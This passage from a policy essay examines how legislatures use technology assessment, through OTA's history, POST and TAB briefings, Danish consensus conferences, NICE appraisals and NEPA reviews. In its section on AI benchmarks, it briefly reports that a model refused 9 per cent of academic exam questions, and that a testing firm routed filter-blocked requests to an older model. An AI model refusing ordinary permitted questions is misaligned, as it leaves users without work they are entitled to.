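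Bechmann also cites the political scientist Volker von Prittwitz, who argued that politicians often pay most attention to environmental dangers when the worst has passed. His explanation was that governments cannot respond effectively, even to severe pollution, without the necessary technology, money and institutions. A warning may therefore have more effect when a remedy is available, even if the danger was greater earlier.

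In a 1992 essay in the same collection, Bechmann and Fritz Gloede distinguish between recognising a danger and acknowledging it. Scientists recognise a danger when they find evidence of it, and politicians acknowledge it when they accept that they must act before the evidence is beyond dispute. An early warning comes before the harm has created any pressure to act, so politicians can find it convincing and still delay acting.

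Their examples come from West Germany. The federal government argued that it could justify banning atrazine, a weedkiller, only with valid and representative results from a particular kind of soil study. It also relied on a large experiment to find out how a speed limit would affect air pollution. Dioxins, dying forests and damage to the North Sea needed no early warning because people already knew about them, and many experts thought the government was doing too little. Bechmann and Gloede observed that the state was also promoting new technologies while it was supposed to guard against their risks.

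They concluded that a warning's fit with political criteria matters more than the quality of the analysis, and they cite Mayntz, whose view is similar. But it can be reasonable to wait for better evidence, especially when a ban would be costly and the harm is uncertain. One way to tell caution from an excuse is to ask a minister, before the study begins, what result would be enough to act on. If the study produces that result and the minister asks for another study, the call for more evidence is probably an excuse.

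### What faster formats leave out

Assessment offices have responded to complaints about lateness by writing shorter reports. The table compares a full OTA assessment with a briefing from Britain's POST and the study of ChatGPT that TAB wrote for the Bundestag in 2023.

| | OTA assessment | POST briefing | TAB's ChatGPT study |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | One to two years | Three to six months | 70 days |
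| **Length** | About 250 pages on average in a 1993 sample | Up to 3,600 words, plus a summary | About 80 pages |
| **Outside experts** | Advisory panel, contractors and reviewers | Up to 15 interviews, and reviewers | Two online workshops |
| **Policy content** | Usually a set of options | Sometimes a list of considerations, but no recommendations | Mostly questions for further discussion |

According to EPTA, POST chose its short format largely because parliamentarians are too busy to read longer documents. POST's head, Bennett (2026), describes in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* how the office produces a briefing. POST first invites contributions from researchers, usually for six to eight weeks. A doctoral student then has 13 weeks to work on the briefing with a member of staff. They finish the literature review by about week three, the interviews by week five and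 a first draft by week eight. Outside reviewers receive the text by week ten and have ten working days to comment.

The literature review is meant to give the writers a basic understanding of the subject and help them decide whom to interview, not to cover everything. A limited review is sensible if other people have already studied the subject thoroughly, because POST can then summarise their work. It is riskier with a new technology, because the main studies may not exist yet.

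Even three to six months is too slow for some parliamentary business. Bennett writes that POST finds it hard to meet parliamentarians' demand on time and cannot anticipate every subject on which they would benefit from a briefing. The House of Commons Library handles more of the urgent requests. POST also publishes shorter Rapid Responses and is developing a quick format that its staff would write with outside experts. A 2026 bill in the US Congress includes a two-week rule for replies.

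TAB's study of ChatGPT shows how quickly an assessment office can work when a committee is in a hurry. The Bundestag's research committee commissioned the study on 10 February 2023 (TAB, *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems*, 2023), ten weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot. The committee published the result on 21 April and held a public session with experts five days later (TAB, *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag*, 2023).

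Albrecht (2023) explains in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* that TAB had no time to commission its usual reports from outside experts. Research on ChatGPT was scarce outside technical subjects, so he relied more than usual on social networks and online media. He aimed to gather knowledge and critical questions quickly, with less emphasis on established scientific evidence. He also focused more on finding questions for further study than on giving the Bundestag specific policy options.

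The work took longer than the 70 days suggest, because TAB already had a project on AI in education and held its first workshop on ChatGPT nine days before the committee formally commissioned the study. An office new to the subject would probably have needed longer or produced a worse study. Parliaments that want quick answers therefore have to fund some expertise before they know what they will ask.

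According to its report on 2023, the experience encouraged TAB to offer short studies on especially topical subjects alongside its full assessments. The next one, on nuclear fusion, started in December 2023 and was due in March 2024. Commercial fusion plants were still a long way off, so little would have been lost with a slower study. But recent advances had attracted attention and created a demand for speed, and a short study could better fit the political calendar.

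Short papers can also go out of date, and although they are quicker to revise than long ones, offices differ in whether they update them. Under its *Editorial policy*, POST does not normally update its publications to reflect new information. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' assessment institute (ÖAW-ITA) wrote a six-page paper for parliament, *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz*, in May 2023 and updated it 18 months later, in November 2024.

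### How an 18-month study of AI would have aged

Suppose a parliament had requested an 18-month study of AI in January 2025. That month, Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of difficult questions from many academic disciplines. The best model in their paper scored 8 per cent on the full set. In June 2026, a month before the study would have been due, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53 per cent, the highest result until then, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. That November, Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

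The test conditions differed, so the rise from 8 to 74.2 per cent does not measure only how much the models improved. The November model could use tools, which may account for part of its score. Its developer also published that result, whereas the 8 per cent came from the test's creators. In June, Claude Fable 5 refused 9 per cent of the questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, used a setting that passed requests blocked by safety filters, including some from this exam, to an older model.

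A mathematics test gives a cleaner comparison. The research group Epoch AI ran all the models on its standard setup with maximum reasoning effort, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. On the hardest problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 88 per cent. A study started after the first result could have been badly out of date within the year.

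On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose by about 45 points in the 17 months to June 2026, or about 2.6 points a month. At that rate, a study that took 70 days would have been about six points out of date when it appeared. But scores jump when a company releases a new model, so a single release can make even a short study out of date. OpenAI released GPT-4 while TAB was working on its ChatGPT paper, ten days before Albrecht's cut-off date for new information. Albrecht reported that ChatGPT had wrongly said 10 kg of iron was heavier than 10 kg of feathers. OpenAI had since tried to improve ChatGPT's mathematics, and he could not check whether this had solved the problem.

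In the imagined study, a statement that AI models fail almost all expert-level questions would have been wrong by the time it was published. Any advice that depended on it would also have been wrong, such as telling a health ministry it could wait several years to decide whether doctors may rely on a chatbot's answers. Forecasts about jobs would have needed rechecking too, since they depend partly on what the models can do.

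Findings about people and companies would have stayed valid longer. Albrecht warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. Higher exam scores do not remove this risk and could make it worse. A clerk will check the answers of a model that fails nine times out of ten, but may stop checking if it succeeds three times out of four. Albrecht also warned of two problems that higher scores do not solve: a few companies with enough money and computing power were coming to dominate development, and people had unequal access to the skills needed to use these systems well.

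One of his examples also bears on Collingridge's question about what people can undo. Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave access to its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and unknown people soon put the model on the internet for anyone to use. Once others have copied a model, the company cannot get every copy back, and that would have been as true in July 2026 as it was in 2023.

Some findings would have been only partly out of date. Albrecht wrote that responsible use was generally limited to fields where users could judge the quality of the answers, or where factual accuracy mattered less. As models make fewer mistakes, people may reasonably use them more widely. But when the questions are as hard as those in Humanity's Last Exam, fewer users can spot the remaining mistakes. The principle still applies, though an assessor would have to reassess which uses it allows.

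A long study could allow for this by keeping test scores in a dated annex and updating it, perhaps with results from the government AI institutes that test models continuously. It could also make its advice conditional, for example by advising the health ministry to review its rules once a model scored 50 per cent on an agreed test. This advice would still have been useful in July 2026, because a model had passed that mark the month before. The committee would need to agree on the test conditions in advance, including whether a model may use tools and how to count refusals. Otherwise, members who did not want a review could argue that the model had not reached 50 per cent.

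## Can assessors be neutral, and does involving the public help?

Assessors can keep party politics out of hiring and reviewing, but they cannot make every choice in a study neutral. Even a sound finding may help one side. OTA built a reputation for neutrality after a bad start in the 1970s, then had to defend it in 1984 when a paper on missile defence angered the Pentagon. Some European bodies tried involving citizens and interest groups in the assessment. This can make a study fairer to the people a technology affects, but there is little evidence that it makes politicians more willing to use the results.

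### Options or a recommendation?

A recommendation is easier to act on than a list of options, but Bechmann warned that an adviser who makes one can lose their independence. To make a recommendation, the adviser first has to decide how much cost or risk is acceptable, and a legislator who would decide differently may distrust the whole study. Listing options avoids this but leaves the legislator with more work.

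Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, defended giving Congress options in a 2006 passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes. He contrasted OTA with the National Academies, which usually try to bring experts to a consensus on what Congress should do. In his view, many members wanted a trustworthy account of the pros and cons so that they could make up their own minds rather than be told what to do.

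Germany's TAB works on the same principle. Grunwald explains that when the Bundestag's research committee approves a TAB report, it confirms only that TAB has done the commissioned work. Members can therefore approve a report whose content they dislike and argue about the content afterwards.

Options can be useful when the analysis behind them is good. In 1994 OTA examined a plan by the Social Security Administration to spend more than $1 billion on new computers. It found the upgrade sound but thought the agency had not worked out how the computers would improve its service. According to The New Atlantis, Congress used OTA's options to save several hundred million dollars. It must have helped that neither party had campaigned on the computers. If a study finds that one party's plan will not work, the plan's supporters will take that as a recommendation against it, even if the study only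 lists options.

### How OTA got away from Senator Kennedy

In May 1977 OTA's first director, Emilio Daddario, announced that he was leaving. William Safire, a New York Times columnist who had written speeches for President Nixon, claimed that Senator Edward Kennedy had forced him out to make room for a Kennedy aide. Norman (1977), in *O.T.A. Caught in Partisan Crossfire*, traced the story to Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican and the vice-chair of OTA's board, who resigned within a week of Daddario. In his resignation letter, printed in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977*, Daddario wrote that he had always planned to leave once the office was established. Many years later he told The New Atlantis that he did not recall Kennedy interfering with OTA's work.

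Holt had lost three arguments with Kennedy. Kennedy opposed reappointing a Texas Instruments executive to the advisory council, citing poor attendance, but Holt thought the real reason was that he and the executive disagreed about policy. He wanted the council to review OTA's performance, but she thought the council was too close to him. He also wanted a quick study of the data behind a proposed ban on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, and she said the study would only support a position he already held.

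Norman agreed that Kennedy dominated the board, but thought this was partly because Kennedy took more interest in it than most members did. Most of the senators on the board, not only Kennedy, had aides inside OTA. The evidence for a Kennedy takeover was therefore weak, but the arrangement made the accusation easy to believe. The board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, but this did not help much when some staff owed their jobs to particular senators. That summer Congress gave OTA about $1.6 million less than it had requested and ordered it to reduce its staff.

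The next director, Russell Peterson, took hiring away from the board. The board also stopped choosing the advisory panels, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), an article about how to rebuild OTA. But more control over the staff also gives a director more room to follow his own opinions. Peterson's deputy later described him as "an avowed environmentalist" whose advocacy was a problem for an office meant to be objective. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, fiercely attacked Peterson over a list of future studies that included population growth and mentioned contraception. Peterson left in early 1979.

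His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, made it a priority to keep OTA out of partisan fights, but its old reputation took years to fade. In *Fat City*, a 1980 book about government waste, the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that many OTA studies dealt with Kennedy's concerns and always agreed with him. He called them "duplicative, frequently shoddy, not altogether objective, and often ignored". In response, an article on the history website Bunk cites a 1977 review in which Congress's auditors found that OTA had made significant contributions in areas that concerned Congress. That finding is evidence that the studies were useful, but it doesn't address the charge of bias.

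In January 1988 an Associated Press reporter wrote that OTA had largely overcome conservatives' suspicions (Reppert (1988), in *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player*). By then or soon afterwards, Republicans had also complained about a series of OTA reports on industrial policy, and Democrats had objected to others on deregulation. Complaints from both parties make it harder to believe that OTA was working for one of them, though they do not prove that the reports were right.

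### The 1984 paper on missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research towards "eliminating the threat posed by strategic nuclear missiles". His programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which newspapers called Star Wars. OTA expected Congress to ask about it and hired Ashton Carter, a physicist and former employee, to study whether lasers and other beam weapons could stop a Soviet attack from space.

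Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, concentrated on the boost phase, when a missile's engines are still burning. A missile could carry ten warheads, so destroying it early would remove all ten. But the boost phase lasted only about three minutes for a missile like the American MX and five for the Soviet SS-18. Studies for the Defense Department had shown that a missile with a 25 per cent smaller payload could finish this phase in under a minute, while still inside the atmosphere, where some beams could not reach it. The Soviet Union could also attack the defensive satellites, build more missiles, or use bombers and cruise missiles. Nobody had yet built beam weapons with the required performance, even in a laboratory.

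Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was so unlikely that neither the public nor policymakers should count on one. He was more cautious about weaker defences, which might protect American missile silos or make a limited attack harder to plan. He called their wisdom "controversial" and wrote that nobody could judge them without first deciding what they were for. Some readers missed this distinction, including John Anderson, a former congressman, who cited the paper in the New York Times to support his view that no strategic defence could work.

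Carter also came close to making a recommendation when he told politicians not to base policy on a perfect defence. A purely technical version would probably have caused nearly as much anger, because a congressional office would still have published a paper calling the president's goal almost unattainable.

The paper had gone through few of OTA's usual checks. A contractor wrote it as a background paper, without an advisory panel, and it cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without the board's approval. Larry Pressler, a Republican senator, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, had asked OTA to publish it before a hearing. Board members received it on a Monday in April 1984. Pressler released it the next day, and on Wednesday Gibbons read large parts of it to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. According to the preface, the paper was not a full assessment, but few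 people would have noticed the difference after the hearing.

On 4 June the deputy secretary of defense, William Taft, asked OTA to withdraw the paper. The Pentagon complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons sent the paper and the criticisms to three reviewers: Charles Townes, a physicist at Berkeley, Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defense. All three praised Carter's work and advised Gibbons to let the paper stand, which he did.

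### The Heritage Foundation's charges

That November the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a detailed attack, *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, in which Warner (1984) accused OTA of revealing secrets, managing the study badly and trying to discredit the president's programme.

The complaint about secrecy had some substance. Carter had seen highly classified material, and he and his OTA manager showed the draft to an Army official instead of seeking formal clearance. The official told them it contained sensitive material belonging to other offices. According to Warner, they apparently did not consult those offices before publishing. Carter argued in the paper that the important points rested on well-known physics and did not need classified detail. The FBI did not investigate, and OTA and the Pentagon began drafting a clearance procedure for future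 reports.

Warner's evidence of bias was mixed. Carter had worked with the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that opposed the programme, and OTA could have expected trouble from hiring him to write alone on such a subject. Warner also dismissed the three reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence, though he gave evidence only for Townes. A better objection to Kent would have been that Carter had thanked him in the paper for his help. On the alleged technical errors, Warner named three groups of critics, including the missile-defence programme's own study team, but did not describe any mistakes.

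Warner wanted to reform OTA, not abolish it. He wrote that Congress needed independent analysis and that OTA's quality controls seemed as careful as those of its sister agencies. He wanted the board to approve every publication and nominate some members of each panel, and the panels to have a veto over reports they considered biased. This would have brought back much of the political control that had caused the trouble in 1977. His proposal to print the criticised agency's comments as an appendix was better, because readers could compare the arguments and the agency could not block the report.

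OTA's full assessment in 1985 was more thorough and more equivocal. A third report, in 1988, concluded that at best "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles could be destroyed, and Democrats used it to argue for scaling back the programme. Shuger suggested in *How to revolutionize Washington with 140 people* that OTA might already have defeated the programme. Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, said in 1988 that OTA had been "obsessed" with proving the initiative wrong and had long ago stopped being objective. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, replied in 2016 that the technology would not have worked as claimed, "so they said so".

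Helms spoke in the same year that the Associated Press called OTA nonpartisan. Both could have been describing the office accurately as they saw it, because most members did not object to most reports, while some Republicans remembered its work on missile defence. Opponents were still accusing OTA of bias when Congress closed it.

### Neutrality as a way to survive

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber gave an influential explanation of OTA's neutrality as a survival strategy. He argued that experts who work for a president serve one person, who can reward their loyalty, whereas OTA served two parties, two chambers and dozens of committees, many of which could hurt it. Siding with one of them would make enemies among the others, so it was safer for OTA to be useful to many without taking sides. Bimber writes, in a passage quoted by Grunwald,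 that OTA's design stressed "both the appearance and reality" of neutral competence.

The events of 1977 fit this well. OTA looked like one senator's office and lost money and a board member, then became more independent and gained support. The missile-defence dispute fits less obviously, since an office that cared only about survival might have avoided the subject. But Gibbons had no safe choice once the paper was out. Withdrawing it would have angered the senators who had requested it, one of them a Republican, and shown every agency that it could get a report suppressed by complaining. Asking outsiders to review the paper gave him a reason not to withdraw it that did not depend on his own politics.

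If Bimber is right, neutrality protects an office only while power is spread out. When one group of leaders can decide its budget, it matters less that everyone else finds the office useful. His argument is about why OTA wanted to be neutral and doesn't settle whether its studies were neutral.

### Sclove's objection

Richard Sclove, an American advocate of public participation in science policy, thought that no study could be neutral in the way OTA's admirers claimed. In a report for the Woodrow Wilson Center, he wrote that OTA had sometimes added to the "misleading impression that public policy analysis can be objective" and hidden the value judgements that go into choosing the question and carrying out the study.

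Missile defence illustrates Sclove's point. A system that stopped half of all warheads would be a disaster if its purpose was to save every city, but might be a success if its purpose was to preserve enough American missiles to deter an attack. Nobody can choose between these purposes using physics alone. Carter did better than Sclove's criticism would suggest, because he discussed both purposes and the disagreement between them. Some of his findings, such as how long a booster burns, did not depend on values. Congressman Sean Casten, who admired OTA, said that politicians could be creative about policy but should not "start by arguing about the laws of thermodynamics".

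Grunwald accepts that nobody can separate facts and values completely. Like Bechmann, he wants assessors to disclose their assumptions so that readers can check the reasoning. He also quotes colleagues who argue that assessors cannot stay neutral when democracy is under pressure. Even with disclosure, experts still choose the assumptions, which is why Sclove wanted ordinary people involved.

Former OTA employees disputed the claim that they had shut the public out, and one called the claim "outrageous". Another, Fred Wood, described participation as a bedrock principle of OTA's work, but conceded that it could fall short of a fair balance. By participation he meant involving organised groups with a stake in the issue. A union and an employers' federation could each get someone onto an OTA panel, but a person who belonged to neither and had not yet formed an opinion had no obvious way to take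 part.

### How a Danish consensus conference works

The Danish Board of Technology designed its consensus conferences for people with no special knowledge of the subject. It advertised or sent out invitations, then chose about 15 volunteers of different ages, occupations and regions. A planning group with varied views oversaw the process and checked the introductory material.

The panel met for two weekends to learn about the subject and decide what it wanted to know. On genetic engineering, citizens might ask who would own a modified plant as well as whether it was safe. They also helped choose the experts who would answer. This gave them some control over the framing of the study, where Sclove thought experts hid their values.

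The conference itself was public and lasted three or four days. The experts answered the citizen panel's questions, and the panel then cross-examined them. The panel withdrew to write its conclusions without the experts, seeking as much agreement as possible. On the last day it read the document aloud to an audience that usually included politicians and journalists. Experts could correct factual mistakes but could not change the panel's opinions.

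A panel of fifteen volunteers cannot represent a whole country, and people willing to give up several weekends are probably unusual. The panel does show what a varied group thinks after hearing the evidence and arguing about it. An opinion poll reaches far more people, but most of them will have thought about the question for only a few seconds.

### Why the Berlin procedure broke down

Between 1991 and 1993, the Berlin Social Science Center brought together industry, public authorities, environmental groups and scientists to assess crops genetically engineered to resist weedkillers. The organisers, including the sociologist Wolfgang van den Daele, hoped that participants could settle some of their differences by examining the evidence together. Participants could influence the questions and the rules, and the project paid for expert reports.

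The environmental groups walked out during the final conference. Fritz Gloede examined the reasons in an essay that Krings and colleagues include in their collection. One reason was that the organisers started from the technology and asked what risks the crops posed. The critics wanted to start from the problem of weeds and compare the crops with other solutions, including organic farming. This difference could decide the result, because a crop might pass a safety test and still be a worse choice than farming without the weedkiller.

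The groups also complained that companies had begun releasing the crops in Germany before the project finished, and that the chemical company Ciba-Geigy had gone back on a statement that it did not want to pursue them. They objected to the emphasis on scientific argument and to the imbalance in resources. Van den Daele replied that supporters and opponents had received roughly equal funding. Gloede thought this missed the point, because a large company can spare specialists for two years much more easily than a small campaign group.

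Industry stayed in the procedure, but it had joined on terms that left little to negotiate. Its representatives, like those from the authorities, treated the procedure as a way to gather information. Van den Daele himself thought that interfering with their freedom to act would have destroyed the basis on which they took part. The critics wanted a say in whether farmers would grow the crops, which the companies had never offered.

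Gloede criticised both sides. He thought the organisers had promised an open discussion but then tried to win acceptance for decisions that others had already made. They also claimed the right to judge who had won the argument. The critics sometimes behaved as though they already had the right answers and needed only the power to impose them. They asked for a much broader study while complaining that this one took too long and produced too much paper.

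Another essay in the collection, by Leonhard Hennen, helps explain why such procedures are fragile. A public controversy can go on indefinitely, and anyone can raise any point. To get a result, organisers have to limit the subject, the participants and the time, and each limit may look like a way of silencing someone. The Berlin participants might have avoided some of the trouble by agreeing beforehand what the study was for, but they might equally have found that they could not agree and never started.

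### Did participation win over politicians?

The best evidence that involving the public helped comes from Denmark. Sclove wrote in *Technology Review* in 1996 that conferences in the late 1980s had influenced parliament to keep genetically modified animals out of a research programme, restrict food irradiation to dry spices, and limit genetic screening by employers and insurers. Most assessment offices cannot point to such specific decisions. But Sclove was campaigning for the method, and some members of parliament may have held these views already.

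Politicians might plausibly like such a panel because it gives them an idea of what voters might accept after thinking about an issue, which an expert report rarely does. Mayntz argued that politicians care above all about support. But they can also see a panel of citizens as a rival, since elected members regard speaking for the public as their own job. Gloede cites Frieder Naschold, who observed in 1987 that politicians feared a challenge from movements outside parliament, while industry feared having to share control of technology with the rest of society. Both therefore tended to restrict participation in practice.

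The Danish board became known abroad for involving citizens but still lost its public status in 2012, which suggests that participation did not secure lasting support. The Berlin procedure could hardly have won politicians over, because, as Gloede complained, its organisers never made clear which political decision it was meant to inform. The officials who attended did not formally represent their agencies. Participants may have learned a good deal from one another without giving members of parliament any reason to pay attention.

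Gloede also thought politicians were entitled to reject what participants agreed. The Berlin organisers had chosen people to represent the range of arguments, not the number of voters behind each one. If the participants' agreement had bound parliament, a small, unelected group would have made the decision.

Bernhard Gill, who spoke for the environmental groups, at first wanted the results to feed directly into policy. After the walkout he came to doubt that such procedures should be tied more closely to decisions, or that politicians should be legally obliged to consider the results. He thought people would be more willing to learn from opponents if no decision depended on the outcome, because otherwise they would bargain and defend their interests.

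## Does a legal duty to use assessments help?

Legal duties to use assessments work best where the question is narrow and the law specifies who must act on the answer. England's National Health Service must pay for treatments that its official assessors recommend. In the United States, federal agencies must study a project's environmental effects before approving it, though they may approve it whatever they find. Such a duty would be much harder to write for broad technology assessment, which deals with open questions about decisions that many people share.

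### Setting up an office or making a rule

Renate Mayntz thought it more important to put pressure on decision-makers to obtain assessments and take them into account than to improve the studies. She did not expect better studies alone to overcome politicians' reasons for ignoring them. She described two ways of building assessment into government. Organisational institutionalisation means creating a body to produce assessments, or giving the job to an existing one. Procedural institutionalisation means obliging decision-makers to use assessments, through a law or a rule of the legislative process. Her examples of procedural rules include compulsory hearings, a requirement to evaluate programmes and report the results to parliament, and sunset laws, which expire unless the legislature renews them.

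OTA, Germany's TAB and Britain's POST are examples of the organisational kind. A committee could request a report and then vote without reading it.

A rule might also improve the studies. Mayntz noted that demand for assessments leads to more of them, and that assessors can improve their methods only through repeated use. But she did not think a rule would keep politics out, because an assessment always favours some industry or group over another. She wrote that assessment needs powerful advocates inside the political system, and they would also have to get the rule passed.

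### How NICE appraises a treatment

Health technology assessment examines what a medical treatment achieves and what it costs, usually to help a health service decide whether to pay for it. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this work. The health secretary first identifies a treatment. According to NICE's *The scope*, NICE then decides which patients the appraisal will cover, which treatments to compare and which outcomes to measure.

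The company that makes the treatment submits the main evidence, and an academic group independent of NICE reviews it, as NICE's *Guide to the processes of technology appraisal* explains. The review matters because the company wants a favourable answer. The drug industry's trade association, the ABPI, found that the cost-effectiveness figure behind the decision was closer to the academic group's estimate than to the company's in 70 per cent of appraisals in 2024–25, up from 55 per cent a year earlier.

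According to NICE's *What is technology appraisal guidance?*, a committee of health professionals and people familiar with the problems of patients and carers then makes a recommendation. NICE publishes a draft for comment and allows time for appeals before it issues the final version.

Committees measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine how long patients live with how well they live. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year at half that quality counts as 0.5. Suppose the current treatment costs £12,000 per patient and gives four years at a quality of 0.5, or 2 QALYs. A new drug costs £60,000 and gives five years at 0.7, or 3.5 QALYs. The drug costs an extra £48,000 for an extra 1.5 QALYs, which is £32,000 per QALY gained. A real appraisal would also give less weight to costs and benefits further in the future.

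The committee compares this figure with a cost-effectiveness threshold. In April 2026 NICE raised its standard threshold from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. The imaginary drug would have been above the old range but is within the new one. The company could bring the cost per QALY down to £25,000 if it cut the price by £10,500 per patient.

Committees use some judgement in applying the range. According to the ABPI, before the change they used a figure at or below the lower end of the range in 56 per cent of appraisals. NICE also sets a much higher threshold for ultra-rare disease treatments, from £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

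In principle, the threshold represents the health that other patients lose when the NHS spends money on a new treatment. If the NHS could gain one QALY for every £20,000 it spent elsewhere, the extra £48,000 would buy 2.4 QALYs for other patients, more than the drug would provide. If a QALY elsewhere cost £40,000, the same money would buy only 1.2, and the drug would be the better choice.

### The duty to pay, and the fight over the threshold

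Under the regulations *The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Constitution and Functions)* (2013), health bodies "must comply" with a NICE recommendation to fund a treatment, normally within three months. NICE can allow longer if the treatment is not yet available in England, or if hospitals first need training, staff or equipment. Ministers may choose what NICE appraises, but the regulations forbid them to direct the substance of a recommendation.

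The NHS can get more time to fund expensive medicines. If a medicine would add more than £40 million to NHS spending in any of the first three years, NHS England negotiates with the company and can ask to phase in the funding. Under its manual, NICE normally limits this delay to three years.

NICE recommends 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluates, or about 70 a year. These figures do not show how much difference the duty makes, because hospitals would have bought some of the medicines anyway. NICE also publishes guidance that doctors are only expected to consider and that gives patients no legal right to a treatment. Researchers could test the duty's effect better by comparing how quickly hospitals adopt similar treatments under each kind of guidance.

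Because the NHS has to pay for what NICE recommends, the threshold matters a great deal to drug companies. In March 2026 a health minister told the House of Lords that the government had agreed to raise it as part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States, according to Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026). The government also gave ministers the power to set the threshold. A consultation on the plan received 203 responses, and 40 per cent of the written comments on the new power raised concerns about political interference.

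The government replied in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) that elected politicians should decide what share of the health budget to spend on new treatments. It left NICE in charge of its other methods. This division is reasonable because the choice involves values as well as evidence. But researchers can estimate what other patients would lose, and a trade negotiation is a poor place to weigh that loss. The regulations stop ministers from overruling an appraisal they dislike, but also give politicians and companies more reason to fight over the number used in every appraisal.

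A duty to fund approved treatments can also delay others. Patients and companies have complained of "NICE blight", when the NHS withholds a treatment until NICE has approved it. A more thorough appraisal may therefore make patients wait longer. According to *National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*, a briefing on a politics website, NICE faced a huge backlog when it began work, which held up new treatments for long periods.

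### What American agencies must consider

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 requires federal agencies to consider the environment before they act. It applies to more than 100,000 actions a year, including decisions to license or fund other people's projects. An agency that can reasonably foresee significant effects must write an environmental impact statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). The agency describes the effects, compares reasonable alternatives and invites public comment.

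Most actions are reviewed in much less detail. Of 192,707 reviews for projects funded by the 2009 economic stimulus, only 841 required a full statement. In about 96 per cent of cases, agencies used a categorical exclusion, which covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect. For most of the rest, they wrote a shorter environmental assessment.

The duty is procedural, so an agency that finds serious harm can still approve the project. The Supreme Court wrote in 1989 that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". People who think an agency has skipped the review or done it inadequately can sue, and a judge can cancel the approval or send it back to the agency. By contrast, nobody could go to court when a committee ignored an OTA report.

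It is much less clear how often these statements change decisions. A 2014 report by Congress's auditors was subtitled "Little Information Exists on NEPA Analyses", and the research the Congressional Research Service cites is mostly about lawsuits and delay. Some effects would also be hard to detect. Agencies prepared 90 per cent fewer full statements a year in the 2020s than in the 1970s. They may have redesigned projects to avoid serious damage, which would be a success for the law, or they may have become better at arguing that the damage was not significant.

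Estimates of how often NEPA leads to lawsuits depend on which projects researchers count. Ruple and Race found that opponents challenged about one NEPA decision in 450, but most of those decisions were routine. Bennon and Wilson found that opponents sued over 28 per cent of selected large infrastructure projects that needed a full environmental impact statement. Of those cases, 89 per cent included a NEPA claim, so about a quarter of the projects faced one. Other researchers call it a "myth" that federal permits cause most project delays.

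Agencies that fear a lawsuit write partly for the judge. Leaving something out is risky and adding a page is easy, so statements grow, and the official who has to decide may read only the summary. In 2023 Congress generally capped statements at 150 to 300 pages and gave agencies two years to complete them. Agencies can still put extra material in appendices, which do not count towards the page limit. The median statement completed in 2024 took 2.2 years.

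### The Utah railway and the Supreme Court

In May 2020 a group of Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, to approve an 88-mile line for carrying crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. A Harvard Law Review commentary, *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), describes what followed. The Board held six public meetings, received over 1,900 comments and published more than 3,600 pages, of which about 600 were the environmental impact statement and the rest were supporting material and replies to comments. It gave its final approval in December 2021, 19 months after the application. Environmental groups and Eagle County in Colorado sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025, 41 months after the approval.

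The Board had conditionally approved the line seven months before it published the statement, but it withheld final approval until it had finished the review. It then attached conditions meant to reduce the environmental damage. The review may therefore have affected how the company would build the line, even if it had little effect on whether the company could build it.

The main dispute was about indirect effects. A new railway would encourage more drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast. The Board estimated that these activities could produce up to 0.8 per cent of national greenhouse gas emissions, but it did not analyse them fully. In 2023 a federal appeals court cancelled the approval, partly for this reason.

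All eight justices who took part in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* sided with the railway, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote the opinion for five of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), the majority held that courts must defer to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of an environmental impact statement, as long as those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". An agency does not have to study separate projects that its decision makes possible, even if it can foresee them. A flawed statement need not stop a project unless there is reason to think a fuller one might have led the agency to reject it.

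The other three justices gave a narrower reason. Railways have to carry any lawful cargo, so the Board could not have rejected the line because of the oil, and studying the oil's effects could not have changed its decision.

Kavanaugh blamed intrusive lower courts for making agencies fear lawsuits and spend ever more time on reviews. The law, he wrote in a passage quoted on Mondaq, was meant to "inform agency decisionmaking, not to paralyze it". It is debatable how much the ruling changed. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), a commentary on a Columbia Law School blog, left open whether the Court had clarified the standard for judges, modified it or announced a new one. According to *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, environmental plaintiffs have lost all eighteen NEPA cases the Supreme Court has decided, so strict enforcement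 had come from lower courts.

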